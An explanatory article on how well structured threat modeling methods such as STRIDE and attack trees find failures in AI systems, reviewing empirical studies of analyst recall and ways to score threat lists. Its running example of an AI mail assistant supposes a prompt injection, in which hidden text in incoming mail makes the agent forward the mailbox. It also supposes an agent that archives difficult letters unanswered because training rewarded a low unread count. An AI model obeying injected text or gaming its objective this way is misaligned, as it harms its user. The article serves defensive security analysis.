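# Do structured threat modeling methods find the failures that actually occur in AI systems?

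## How structured threat modeling works

Threat modeling is the practice of listing what could go wrong with a system while its designers can still change it. Structured methods guide the search with a diagram, a set of categories or a tree. Security engineers developed most of these methods to protect ordinary software from human intruders. AI systems sometimes fail with no intruder involved, and it is an open question how many of their actual failures these methods find.

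The exercise produces a threat model, a written list of what could go wrong, usually with planned countermeasures. Microsoft first documented a method for making one in April 1999, when *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) urged the company's product teams to check their designs against six categories of threat, abbreviated STRIDE. Later that year the security writer Bruce Schneier described attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), written for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, compared twelve methods and called STRIDE the most mature and attack trees one of the oldest and most widely applied.

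### The four questions

Most current methods are ways of answering four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether the team did a good job. Adam Shostack, who was formerly responsible for threat modeling in Microsoft's development process, settled their wording between 2006 and 2014.

Many people phrase the first question as "What are we building?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, advises against this wording because "building" suggests that a team has to analyze the whole product, including parts it finished long ago and can no longer easily change. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by practitioners including Shostack, softens the last question to whether the team did a "good enough" job.

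The last question is the hardest to answer. Shostack writes that it was at first a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found some threats and had filed them as bugs. Shostack later added more subjective tests, such as whether the participants would do it again. Over the long run, a team can also check whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems than before. Only this last comparison tests the team's list of threats against evidence from outside the exercise.

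Much also depends on who takes part. In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) examined 20 projects that Toreon, a Belgian firm, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Typically, a group sketches the system on a whiteboard and searches the sketch for threats together, then an expert works through the results alone. Projects took about 69 hours on average. In the one project with a breakdown by phase, the search for threats took roughly a third of the experts' time. Experienced practitioners relied on what they already knew rather than systematically consulting prepared lists of threats. Yskout and colleagues concluded that the practice was still largely ad hoc after twenty years.

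### STRIDE, worked through on a mail assistant

Each of the six STRIDE categories is the violation of a property that a secure system should have.

| Category | What happens | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone or something passes for another | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone modifies data or code without the right to | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation |
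| Information disclosure | Someone sees information they have no right to see | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains capabilities without authorization | Authorization |

(Repudiation is probably the least familiar word here. A chart that Shostack used to teach Microsoft's developers illustrates it with "I didn't send that email.")

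*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides the method into four steps: draw the system, map its elements to the threat categories, identify concrete threats, and document them. For example, the system could be an AI mail assistant that reads a user's mail, answers questions about it and sends replies. This assistant is an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools over several steps.

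The drawing is a data flow diagram (DFD), which shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The assistant has two outside parties, the user and a correspondent who writes to the user. It has two processes, the mail server and the agent, and two stores, the mailbox and the agent's memory, where the agent keeps notes from one session to the next. Nine flows connect them:

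- mail from the correspondent to the server, and from the server to the correspondent (2);
- mail from the server into the mailbox, and from the mailbox to the agent (2);
- requests from the user to the agent, and answers from the agent to the user (2);
- outgoing mail from the agent to the server (1);
- notes from the agent to its memory, and from the memory back to the agent (2).

Analysts also draw dotted lines to mark trust boundaries, where the two sides have different privileges. One runs between the correspondent and the mail server.

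Nobody examines an element that is missing from the diagram, so mistakes in the drawing carry into later steps. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 guide by four Microsoft practitioners including Hernan and Lambert, works through a fictional sales database whose first diagram shows data going in but no one reading it. The customer had not mentioned a reader. The guide's rules of thumb are that every data store needs a reader and a writer, and that data must pass through a process to get from a person to a store. The mail assistant's diagram follows both rules, but it shows the entire language model as one circle labeled "agent." It omits the model's training data and the developer's standing instructions, and a team that included them would get a longer list of threats.

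In the mapping step the analyst looks up which categories apply to each type of element.

| Element type | Categories | Pairs per element | In the mail assistant | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Process | All six | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 9 | 27 |
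| Total | | | 15 | 49 |

So a small diagram with fifteen elements gives 49 element-category pairs to consider. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* reports that a typical diagram there had between 10 and 150 elements. At two or more pairs per element, a diagram with 150 elements has at least 300 pairs.

Shostack traces the mapping to an unpublished analysis of recorded software vulnerabilities, including those that Microsoft's response center handled. The table therefore summarizes what had already gone wrong with a certain kind of product. Shostack made "no claim of universal applicability" for it, and suggested that organizations with other products might extend or replace the list. Microsoft made one exception to the table by adding a repudiation check for any store that serves as a log, because an attacker may want to delete the evidence. If the assistant's developers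 relied on the agent's memory as the record of what the agent had done, they would need to add this check for the memory, which would bring the number of pairs to fifty.

A pair is only a prompt. Mechanically expanded, it becomes a sentence like "User can be spoofed," an example that Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, give of what traditional tools produce. In the elicitation step the analyst has to turn the prompt into something that could happen to this system, or dismiss it on the strength of an assumption written down earlier (that the mail server already authenticates users, say). Here are four results for the mail assistant:

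- **Correspondent, spoofing:** a stranger writes under the name of the user's manager and asks for a contract, and the agent sends it.
- **Flow from agent to server, information disclosure:** someone on the network reads outgoing mail because the connection is unencrypted.
- **Agent memory, tampering:** an intruder adds a false note saying that invoices now go to a different address, and the agent acts on it a week later.
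- **Agent, elevation of privilege:** a correspondent hides in a message an order to forward the whole mailbox, and the agent obeys, using the user's access rights.

The hidden order is an example of prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. The spoofed manager and the unencrypted connection could appear in the threat model of any mail program from 2006, but prompt injection could not. The entry "agent, elevation of privilege" is of little help to an analyst who does not already know that language models sometimes follow instructions in the text they process. The trust boundary may even mislead the analyst. Hernan and colleagues recommend spending more effort on flows that cross a boundary than on flows inside one, which is sensible for a database. In the assistant, however, the stranger's text crosses the boundary on its way to the server,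 then passes from the mailbox to the agent through an internal flow that looks comparatively safe.

Microsoft's handbook makes the prompts more concrete with twelve threat trees, each a branching checklist of ways one category of threat can affect one type of element. Hernan and colleagues had already discussed their sales database at length, including tampering with the flow of sales figures, when the relevant tree led them to ask about defenses against replay, an old and simple attack that their analysis had missed until then. A salesperson might submit the same genuine figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii.

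STRIDE prescribes no format for the final step, documentation. Scandariato and colleagues had their participants write up each threat as a misuse case. Sindre and Opdahl proposed misuse cases in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* as an extension of use cases, which software teams write to describe what a system should do. Alexander's *Misuse Cases* (2003) defines a misuse case as a use case from a hostile actor's point of view. Countermeasures enter the threat model through a field in the template that Scandariato and colleagues chose, which records how to prevent or detect the misuse.

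### Attack trees

An attack tree has an attacker's goal at its root and the ways to reach it as branches. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node because it succeeds only if the attacker both listens to a conversation and gets the owner to say the combination during it.

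Once the analyst has assigned a cost to each leaf, the costs of the other nodes follow:

- cost of an OR node = min(c₁, …, cₙ)
- cost of an AND node = c₁ + … + cₙ

If listening in costs $25,000 and steering the owner into saying the combination costs $50,000, then eavesdropping, which requires both, costs $75,000. In Schneier's example, a bribe costs $20,000 and threats cost $60,000, so the cheapest of the three ways to get the combination from the owner costs $20,000. If the safe's user then raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, which pushes the price of a bribe up to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because a rational attacker switches to threats.

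An OR node takes the minimum value among its alternatives, so an analyst who forgets one will either get the right answer or think the system safer than it is. Schneier acknowledges that an analyst may always have forgotten an attack, and recommends passing the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary. The method offers little other protection against omissions. Shevchenko and colleagues note that it assumes analysts have considerable security expertise and gives them no guidelines for assessing subgoals or attacks.

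For the mail assistant, one tree might have "read the user's private mail" at its root. Stealing the password would be one branch. Another would be an AND node, which requires the attacker both to get a message into the mailbox and to word it so that the agent forwards other messages. The tree can show with little effort that the agent gives an attacker a way around a strong password. But the root has to be something that somebody wants, so harm that no one is pursuing has no natural place in the tree.

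### Personas, cards and privacy categories

Some methods focus more directly on the attacker or the victim. In Persona non Grata, analysts describe a few typical people who might misuse the system, including their motives and skills, and then examine the design from those people's point of view. Security Cards is a deck of 42 brainstorming cards about whom an attack could hurt, why someone would attack, and what resources and methods they would use.

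LINDDUN applies STRIDE's approach to privacy. It starts from the same kind of diagram but uses seven different categories. Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues list them in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* as linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. STRIDE treats non-repudiation as a property to protect, but LINDDUN treats it as a threat, since a whistleblower may need to be able to deny having sent something. Two analysts working from the same diagram can therefore disagree about whether a log file is a safeguard or a threat, depending on which method they use.

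### Attacks, emergent failures and goal-level failures

AI failures differ in whether someone attacks the system and in where the harm comes from. The mail assistant can illustrate three kinds.

In an **attack**, someone deliberately exploits a weakness in the system. The correspondent with the hidden order is an attacker whether the target is the model or the mail server.

An **emergent failure** is harm that arises from the interaction of parts, or from training, and is not visible in any single component. Suppose the agent writes "meeting possibly on Tuesday" in its memory. Later it reads the note and saves a summary of it, and after a few rounds of this the note says that the meeting is on Tuesday. The user misses the meeting, which was on a different day. The memory store kept exactly what it received, every data flow carried its data intact, and each summary was reasonable on its own.

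A **goal-level failure** is harm caused by a system pursuing an objective that its developers or users did not intend. For example, if the developers trained the agent to keep the number of unread messages low, it might learn to archive difficult ones without answering them. This would involve no break-in, and the agent would use only permissions it had been granted.

The 1999 paper that introduced STRIDE covers accidents as well as attacks. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise," with an undesirable effect on the system's resources, and use "attack" only for the act of a malicious intruder. Their examples of tampering include data corrupted by faulty code. But STRIDE's six categories cover accidents mainly where these have the same effects as an attack would, and later guides focus mostly on what an attacker might do. The paper's closest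 example to a misbehaving agent is "trust abuse," in which software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy requirements, intentionally or not. Kohnfelder and Garg list it separately, among threats "beyond the basic" six that software alone cannot fully address.

Practitioners have also long known that analyzing parts one by one has limits. Hernan and colleagues concede that they cannot show that components that each resist spoofing will still resist it when joined, and say that threats often appear only when systems are combined. Shostack is wary of the obvious remedy, a bigger diagram, because a wider view reduces the share of findings that the team doing the work can act on.

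### Omissions and blind spots

A threat model can miss a failure in two ways. An **omission** is a threat that the method could have produced but the analyst did not report. For example, an analyst might skip the pair "agent memory, tampering" and never think of the false invoice note. A **blind spot** is a failure that the method gives no prompt to find, however carefully the analyst applies it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter from a textbook co-written by one of STRIDE's inventors, gives a clear example, in which a medical device malfunctions after a configuration error and injures a patient. None of STRIDE's six categories covers physical harm, so the chapter half-seriously proposes a seventh letter, D for "damage" or "danger."

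Omissions and blind spots need different fixes. More time, a second analyst or a better checklist can reduce omissions but does little for blind spots, which need different categories or a different kind of method, such as the hazard analyses FMEA and STPA from safety engineering. Recall is the share of known threats that an analysis reports. Either problem can lower it, so a team cannot tell from a recall score alone which fix it needs.

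An omission can be hard to tell from a blind spot, because someone who already knows what went wrong can nearly always find a category that fits it. Hernan and colleagues classify the removal of a salesperson from a list as tampering, remark that it could equally be denial of service, and advise readers not to worry about the terminology. Such loose classification is fine for finding threats but too lenient for judging a method afterwards. A fairer test is whether the method's prompt, read in advance, would have led a competent analyst to the failure. By that test, a missed prompt injection is an omission, at least once the technique is publicly known, because the pair "agent, elevation of privilege" identifies the right element and the right kind of harm. The agent that archives difficult letters is in a blind spot, because none of the 49 pairs would lead an analyst to ask what the agent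 learned to pursue. The drifting note about Tuesday's meeting could be either, depending on whether the analyst thinks tampering needs a culprit.

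## How a list of threats can be scored

Nobody has a complete list of the threats to any real system. Attackers keep inventing techniques, and an analyst can always split a threat more finely, so that one entry about forged mail becomes five about different kinds of forgery. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) say in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* that the number of valid threats has no theoretical upper limit. Recall is therefore always measured against a reference set, such as an expert's list, and the same threat model gets a different score against a different set.

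Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of threat modeling. In 2020, Yskout and colleagues named validated metrics for the process and its outcome as an open research problem. In *ThreMoLIA* (2025), Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov still found no established metrics or agreed benchmark. They planned to collect measures from the literature and have security specialists vet them. Verreydt and colleagues observe that current evaluations rely mostly on precision and recall.

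### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of reported threats that are valid. If a team reports 12 threats to the mail assistant and a reviewer accepts 9, precision is 9/12, or 75%. Recall is the share of threats on a reference list that the team found. If an expert's list has 15 threats and 6 of them are among the team's 9 valid ones, recall is 6/15, or 40%.

That leaves three valid threats that the expert did not think of. If a scorer counts everything outside the expert's list as an error, precision is 6/12, or 50%. Recall is 9/18, also 50%, if the scorer instead adds the three to that list. So percentages from two studies are comparable only if the scorers treated these extra threats the same way.

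Both measures also give a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) had two small teams of industry experts analyze a phone app that updates the software in vehicles. One team used ordinary STRIDE and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant that starts from the most valuable assets. The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, but 8 of the eSTRIDE team's threats were high priority, compared with 4 of the STRIDE team's.

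### Agreement between analysts

Comparing two analysts' lists requires no external standard. If both lists contain only valid threats but differ, at least one analyst has missed a threat.

The natural measure for open-ended lists is overlap, the number of threats on both lists divided by the number of distinct threats across the two. If analyst A finds 20 threats, analyst B finds 15, and 6 are on both lists, there are 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 distinct threats and the overlap is 6/29, or 21%. The overlap could have been at most 15/20, or 75%, because the lists differ in length. Tuma's two teams had 6 correct threats in common, an overlap of 6/19, or 32%, though their lists may differ partly because they used different techniques.

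Cohen's kappa suits a different task, in which two people answer the same fixed set of yes-or-no questions. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, work through an example with fifty items, the same as the number of element-category pairs in the mail assistant's diagram when the agent's memory serves as a log. Suppose two analysts mark each pair as needing action or not. Both say yes to 25 pairs, both say no to 15, and each alone says yes to 5. They agree on 40 of 50, so pₒ = 0.80. Each says yes 60% of the time, so pₑ = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58, which by a common convention counts as moderate agreement. Even with fifty items, the 95% confidence interval is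 wide, from 0.31 to 0.86.

The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are no, which may happen when analysts dismiss most pairs. In another of Lewis and Sauro's examples, two people agreed on 96% of 52 items, but kappa was only 0.73 because both had answered no on 47 of them.

Kappa does not work for open-ended lists, because nobody can count the threats that both analysts missed. That cell of the table is always zero, so putting A's 20 and B's 15 threats into the formula gives a kappa of −0.61, which would mean that the two agreed less than expected by chance.

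### Five yardsticks

Most evaluations score a threat model against an expert's list. An expert can think of threats that are in no catalog and can judge which ones make sense for the system. But Adamov and colleagues point out that experts also miss threats, disagree with one another and write at different levels of detail. A low score may mean that the analyst overlooked something, or that the analyst and the expert think differently. If both learned the same method, they probably both miss the threats it doesn't cover. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) builds four baselines that represent the work of both novices and experts, instead of relying on a single list.

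It takes less work to score a list against **the method's own catalog**, such as the leaves of Microsoft's twelve threat trees. This shows exactly which prompts an analyst skipped, but it can't reveal threats missing from the catalog itself. An analyst who covers every leaf for the mail assistant will score 100% even without mentioning an agent that learns to archive difficult letters.

People who study the catalog may not notice the gap either. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was shown as two. Similarly, splitting one leaf of a catalog into two doubles its weight in the score.

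**Planted vulnerabilities** are flaws that programmers deliberately build into a test application. Adamov and colleagues used two such applications, one with 7 known vulnerabilities and one with 63, to compare two threat modeling tools. They gave the tools only diagrams and descriptions, and brought out the list of vulnerabilities for the scoring:

coverage = vulnerabilities matched by at least one threat / known vulnerabilities

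The flaws really exist, whereas an expert's list may include threats that don't. But they are only the flaws that the application's makers thought to plant. Coverage also carries no penalty for irrelevant entries, so a tool could score well by listing everything. Test applications are often public, so the answers may be in a language model's training data. Adamov and colleagues renamed both applications to reduce this risk.

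**Red-team findings** come from people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. They can reveal attacks that work on the finished system and that no catalog lists yet. They cannot show that a threat is unreal, since the red team may have lacked the time or skill to carry it out. A team that spends a week trying to steal mail is also unlikely to see a note in the agent's memory change gradually over several months. Jedrzejewski and colleagues mention that red teams sometimes plan their attacks from a threat model, in which case their findings partly repeat the list under test.

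**Later incidents** are the only yardstick based on harm that actually happened, with or without an attacker, so they are the best way to find what a threat model missed. But they arrive late, often after the system has changed, and people record only some of them. A harder problem is that good countermeasures remove the evidence. If the team foresaw the false invoice note and protected the agent's memory, no incident will ever confirm that entry, so incidents are a poor measure of the threat model's precision.

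### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats are missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) examined how well the method works for software inspections, where each inspector's reading of a document counts as a catch.

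The simplest version multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the number of shared items:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

For the two analysts above, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. A found 6 of B's 15 threats, or 40%. If B's threats are a fair sample of all threats, then A's 20 are also 40% of the total, so the total is 50. Together the analysts found 29, which leaves 21 on neither list.

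For Tuma's two teams, the formula gives 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats in total, of which 7 are on neither list. This is only an illustration, because the formula requires both teams to search the same set of threats, and the teams drew their own diagrams.

The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent and that every threat is equally easy to find. Analysts with the same training violate the first assumption because they learned the same examples and look in the same places, so B is especially likely to find the threats that A finds. Suppose that a shared course raises the number of threats that both analysts find from 6 to 10, while the lists stay the same length. The estimate drops to 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The analysts have now found 25 distinct threats, and only 5 seem to be missing instead of 21, though the system is no safer. Differences in difficulty also lower the estimate,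 because both analysts find the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones.

Epidemiologists face this problem when they count cases of a disease from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis for the national database are often the same people who report the case elsewhere. The registers are then likely to miss the same patients, which makes the estimated total too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because two are not enough to test whether they are independent. Briand and colleagues likewise found that defect estimates from real inspections tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a more complex estimator that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

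The estimate also leaves out blind spots, because a threat that nothing prompts analysts to look for is very unlikely to appear on any list. At best, the 50 estimates how many threats analysts like A and B could find, and the 21 are omissions.

Scoring mistakes can instead raise the estimate. If a quarter of A's entries are invalid and all of B's are valid, the correct estimate is 15 × 15 / 6, or about 38, rather than 50. If the scorer twice fails to notice that two differently worded entries describe the same threat, the shared count falls to 4 and the estimate rises to 75.

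### What counts as a hit

Recall, overlap and capture-recapture all depend on someone deciding that two descriptions refer to the same thing. Researchers who test the usability of software have studied this step more closely than security researchers have. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 2008), 52 novices matched the same set of problem descriptions using four techniques, which led to different matches. In another experiment, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had individuals, teams and independent experts match problems that 50 novices had found. The three kinds of matching showed similar amounts of agreement between the novices but "fundamentally disagree about which problems are similar," so similar agreement scores can come from quite different matches.

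Software can make the matching repeatable. Mollaeefar and colleagues used sentence transformers, language models that convert sentences into numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. The matches can still be wrong, because similar sentences can describe different threats, as in "an intruder reads the agent's memory" and "an intruder changes the agent's memory."

The way partial matches are counted can greatly change a score. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compares a generated threat model with a hidden list of 11 threats. The threat model fully covered 5 of them and partly covered the other 6. Recall is 45% if partial matches don't count, 73% if each counts as half, and 100% if each counts in full.

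Vague entries cause the most trouble in scoring. An entry such as "the model may misbehave" matches every possible AI incident, so it would give a threat model perfect recall without helping anyone decide what to fix. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) describes the same weakness in usability testing, where vague criteria let evaluators accept anything as a problem.

Tuma and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a threat was correct only if the team put it in the right place in the diagram, described a realistic attack or identified a vulnerability, and stayed consistent with its own assumptions. One of the STRIDE team's entries read "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The recordings showed that the team had agreed on this without discussing how it could happen. Tuma and colleagues marked 15 of the team's 27 entries, including this one, as having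 insufficient information. They left all 15 out of the calculation, which gave the team a precision of 100%. If they had counted those entries as failures, the precision would have been 12/27, or 44%.

For AI systems the rule needs one change, because requiring an attack or a vulnerability would exclude many failures that have no attacker. A more general test counts an entry as a hit only if it named the component, the cause and the consequence before the event. "Agent, elevation of privilege" fails because it gives no cause. "The agent obeys an order hidden in incoming mail and forwards the mailbox" passes. So does "the agent archives difficult letters because training rewarded a low unread count, and the user never answers them," which involves no attacker. Entries like these are also more useful to developers. Verreydt and colleagues suggest that a useful description pinpoints the design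 flaw, explains why it matters and fits the system at hand.

The test still leaves room for judgment. If the hidden order arrives in a calendar invitation instead of a message, the entry about incoming mail could count as a hit, since the cause is the same: the agent mistook a stranger's text for an instruction. It could also count as a miss, because a team that filtered only its mail would have been unprotected. I'm inclined to call this a partial match, but scorers need to choose how specific a match must be before they see the incidents.

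### Hindsight

An old entry about "unauthorized disclosure" can look like a prediction after an agent has leaked a mailbox. Dating the list and freezing it before the events prevents later additions, but scorers can still read the old entries generously.

Decoys, which are invented but plausible incidents, can help show whether a list matches real incidents only because its wording is vague. The scorer matches a mixture of real incidents and decoys to the list without knowing which are which. If the list matches 9 of 10 real incidents and 8 of 10 decoys, most of its apparent success comes from vague wording. If it matches 6 real incidents and 1 decoy, the lower recall is more impressive. Two scorers can also work separately, and kappa is a suitable measure of their agreement because they answer the same fixed set of questions (does this entry match this incident?).

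Hindsight can also make scorers too harsh, because once an attack is famous, it seems like one any competent analyst would have listed. A scorer therefore needs to know both when the technique became public and when the team finished its list. If the team finished before prompt injection was widely known, the omission still lowers recall but is weak evidence that the analysts were careless.

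## How many known threats analysts find

Microsoft documented STRIDE in 1999, but Scandariato and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet measured how much effort it takes or how well it works. Their study was the first to do so. Teams of students found on average 36% of the threats that applied to a system, even though they had a catalog that listed all of those threats.

### The first measurement of STRIDE

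The participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science, who took the same course in three different years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analyzed a digital publishing system, in which journalists write and update a newspaper's editions, advertisers place ads and subscribers read the newspaper. The documentation was about 50 pages long. The students attended three lectures of two and a half hours each, started work in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home.

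At this stage the system had no authentication, logging or encryption. Teams could analyze all of it or choose a part. Their diagrams had 14 elements on average, about as many as the mail assistant's diagram.

Two of the researchers scored the reports. They first decided which leaves of Microsoft's twelve threat trees applied to the system, then each read the reports separately. They accepted a threat if it clearly matched a leaf, fitted the stated assumptions and was realistic. They disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats the teams reported, and settled those by discussion.

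Each team had about 60 threats to find, because the researchers counted a leaf as missed only if the team gave no valid example of it anywhere. A team that described eavesdropping on one data flow did not have to repeat it for the others. The researchers allowed this because Microsoft's guidance lets analysts treat similar elements as one. Trying every applicable leaf on every element would have produced 214 threats for an average diagram.

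| Team | Elements in diagram | Valid threats | Missed threats | Invalid threats | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 96% |
| 6 | 10 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 63% |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 38 | 6 | 37% |
| 1 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 3 | 29% |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 45 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 47 | 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 23 | 13 | 48 | 4 | 21% |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 13% |

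Mean precision was 81% and mean recall was 36%. Mean recall overstates what a typical team achieved because team 9 did far better than the rest. Median recall was 26%, and the mean without team 9 was 29%.

Team 9, which had five members and the smallest diagram, found 53 of 55 applicable threats but also reported the most invalid threats. Its result shows that students could find nearly all the applicable threats in the catalog, so the catalog itself did not prevent other teams from finding the ones they missed.

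In the third year, four teams of four students first added authentication and authorization to the system and then applied STRIDE. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, with 47 elements on average. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31. These figures are rougher because there were only four teams and one expert scored the results. Still, they make it less likely that recall was low only because the original system had no defenses.

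### Why the teams missed so much

The reference set consisted of leaves from the catalog the teams were using, so every miss in this study was an omission of a threat the catalog covered.

Scandariato and colleagues searched the reports for patterns in the two categories with the most misses, information disclosure and denial of service. They found no particular threat that teams regularly forgot. They had the impression that the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students. The trees had as many as 16 leaves for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service. For denial of service, teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found.

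The researchers did not test this explanation. Tiredness, which they mention as a possible influence, could have left the same scattered gaps, and so could a feeling that the report was already long enough for a good grade. But if overload was the cause, adapting STRIDE to AI by adding leaves to the trees might lead analysts to skip a larger share of the prompts, even though the longer catalog would cover some threats that the current one omits.

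Teams that spent more time did not find more valid threats, although with only ten teams, a weak relationship could have gone undetected. Teams spent 25 person-hours on average, about half of them finding threats and half writing them up. Excluding the writing, they found 1.8 valid threats an hour. At that rate, a single analyst would need up to 7 working days to analyze the smallest diagram exhaustively and up to 26 for the largest. In the third year, the average time rose to 74 hours, and productivity fell to 0.5 valid threats an hour.

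Teams that rated the search for threats as harder found more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that awareness of the difficulty leads to better results. The reverse is also possible, since a team that works through every leaf has more reason to find the task hard.

Most students rated drawing the diagram and mapping its elements as easy, and the remaining steps as of normal difficulty. They also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, which the researchers confirmed when they discussed the results with the students at the final exams. A team that relies on its own impression to answer the last of the four questions, whether it did a good job, will probably be too confident.

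Invalid threats were most common under repudiation, where teams reported about as many invalid threats as valid ones. Many of the invalid ones were unrealistic or too vague to assess. The researchers took this as a sign that students had not understood the category.

### Better requirements despite the gaps

A team can miss two thirds of the applicable threats and still learn something useful. In the third year, the researchers compared the security requirements that the four teams wrote before and after applying STRIDE.

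Before the analysis, all four teams neglected authentication, although the assignment explicitly asked for it. They assumed the system would know who its users were. Their access rules covered creating, requesting and updating information, but not deleting it.

The teams then considered how customers could tell the real publisher from a scam. They required hard-to-guess passwords and expiring sessions, and proposed monitoring login requests for signs of guessing. They also planned for the failure of their first defenses, for example by encrypting stored data in case an insider got around the access rules.

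Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the same system twice, since no comparison group revised its requirements without STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues call the observations preliminary. They also note that some of the later requirements were too low-level and referred to data stores rather than the information in them, which they attribute to the data flow diagram.

### STRIDE by element and by interaction

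The table of 49 pairs for the mail assistant uses STRIDE per element, which considers each element separately. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst considers a sender, a flow and a receiver together, such as the mailbox passing a message to the agent. Shostack calls this variant "too complex to use without a reference chart handy," but says it leads to the same number of threats.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested that claim with 110 master's students. Fourteen teams used the per-element technique and thirteen used the per-interaction technique. Each team had four hours to analyze a home monitoring system with sensors, a gateway in the house and a cloud service. One researcher prepared a separate reference list of threats for each team's diagram.

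The per-element teams found 14.3 valid threats on average and missed 8.8, with a mean recall of 0.62. The per-interaction teams found 11.6 and missed 11.8, with a mean recall of 0.49. Precision was about 0.60 in both groups. The difference in recall was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it would not remain so after the usual correction for the three measures the researchers tested. The researchers suggest that the per-interaction teams may have done worse because the documentation was more complicated and they drew somewhat larger diagrams.

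The students found fewer valid threats than the publishing teams, averaging 14.3 compared with 21.1. Their recall was higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.36, only because their reference lists were shorter. The lists for the home monitoring diagrams had about 23 entries, while the list in the publishing study had about 60. The two studies also used different versions of STRIDE per element, as Tuma and Scandariato point out.

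The students mostly reported well-known attacks such as phishing and stolen credentials. They were more likely to be right about data flows that cross a trust boundary than about processes and data stores inside the system, which in the mail assistant are the agent and its memory.

Most participants correctly guessed that between 50% and 75% of their threats were valid, but fewer than half accurately judged how complete their list was. Analysts can reread a listed threat to judge whether it makes sense, but they can't do this for threats they never thought of.

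In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs and had about two hours instead of four. Teams found only five or six valid threats on average, and precision was 0.40 for STRIDE-per-element and 0.43 for STRIDE-per-interaction. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall.

Strict scoring partly explains the lower precision. An entry without a description or stated assumptions counted as invalid even if it named the right element and category. One team handed in 7 valid threats and 63 invalid ones.

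This time the per-interaction teams did slightly better. The difference was not statistically significant, but Mbaka and Tuma also could not show that the variants were equivalent, which they defined as being within five percentage points on precision and half a threat per hour on productivity. The groups were small and their results varied widely, so the experiment was very unlikely to settle the question. Together, the two experiments give a team little reason to expect that it will find more threats with one variant than the other.

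### Attack trees, misuse cases and LINDDUN

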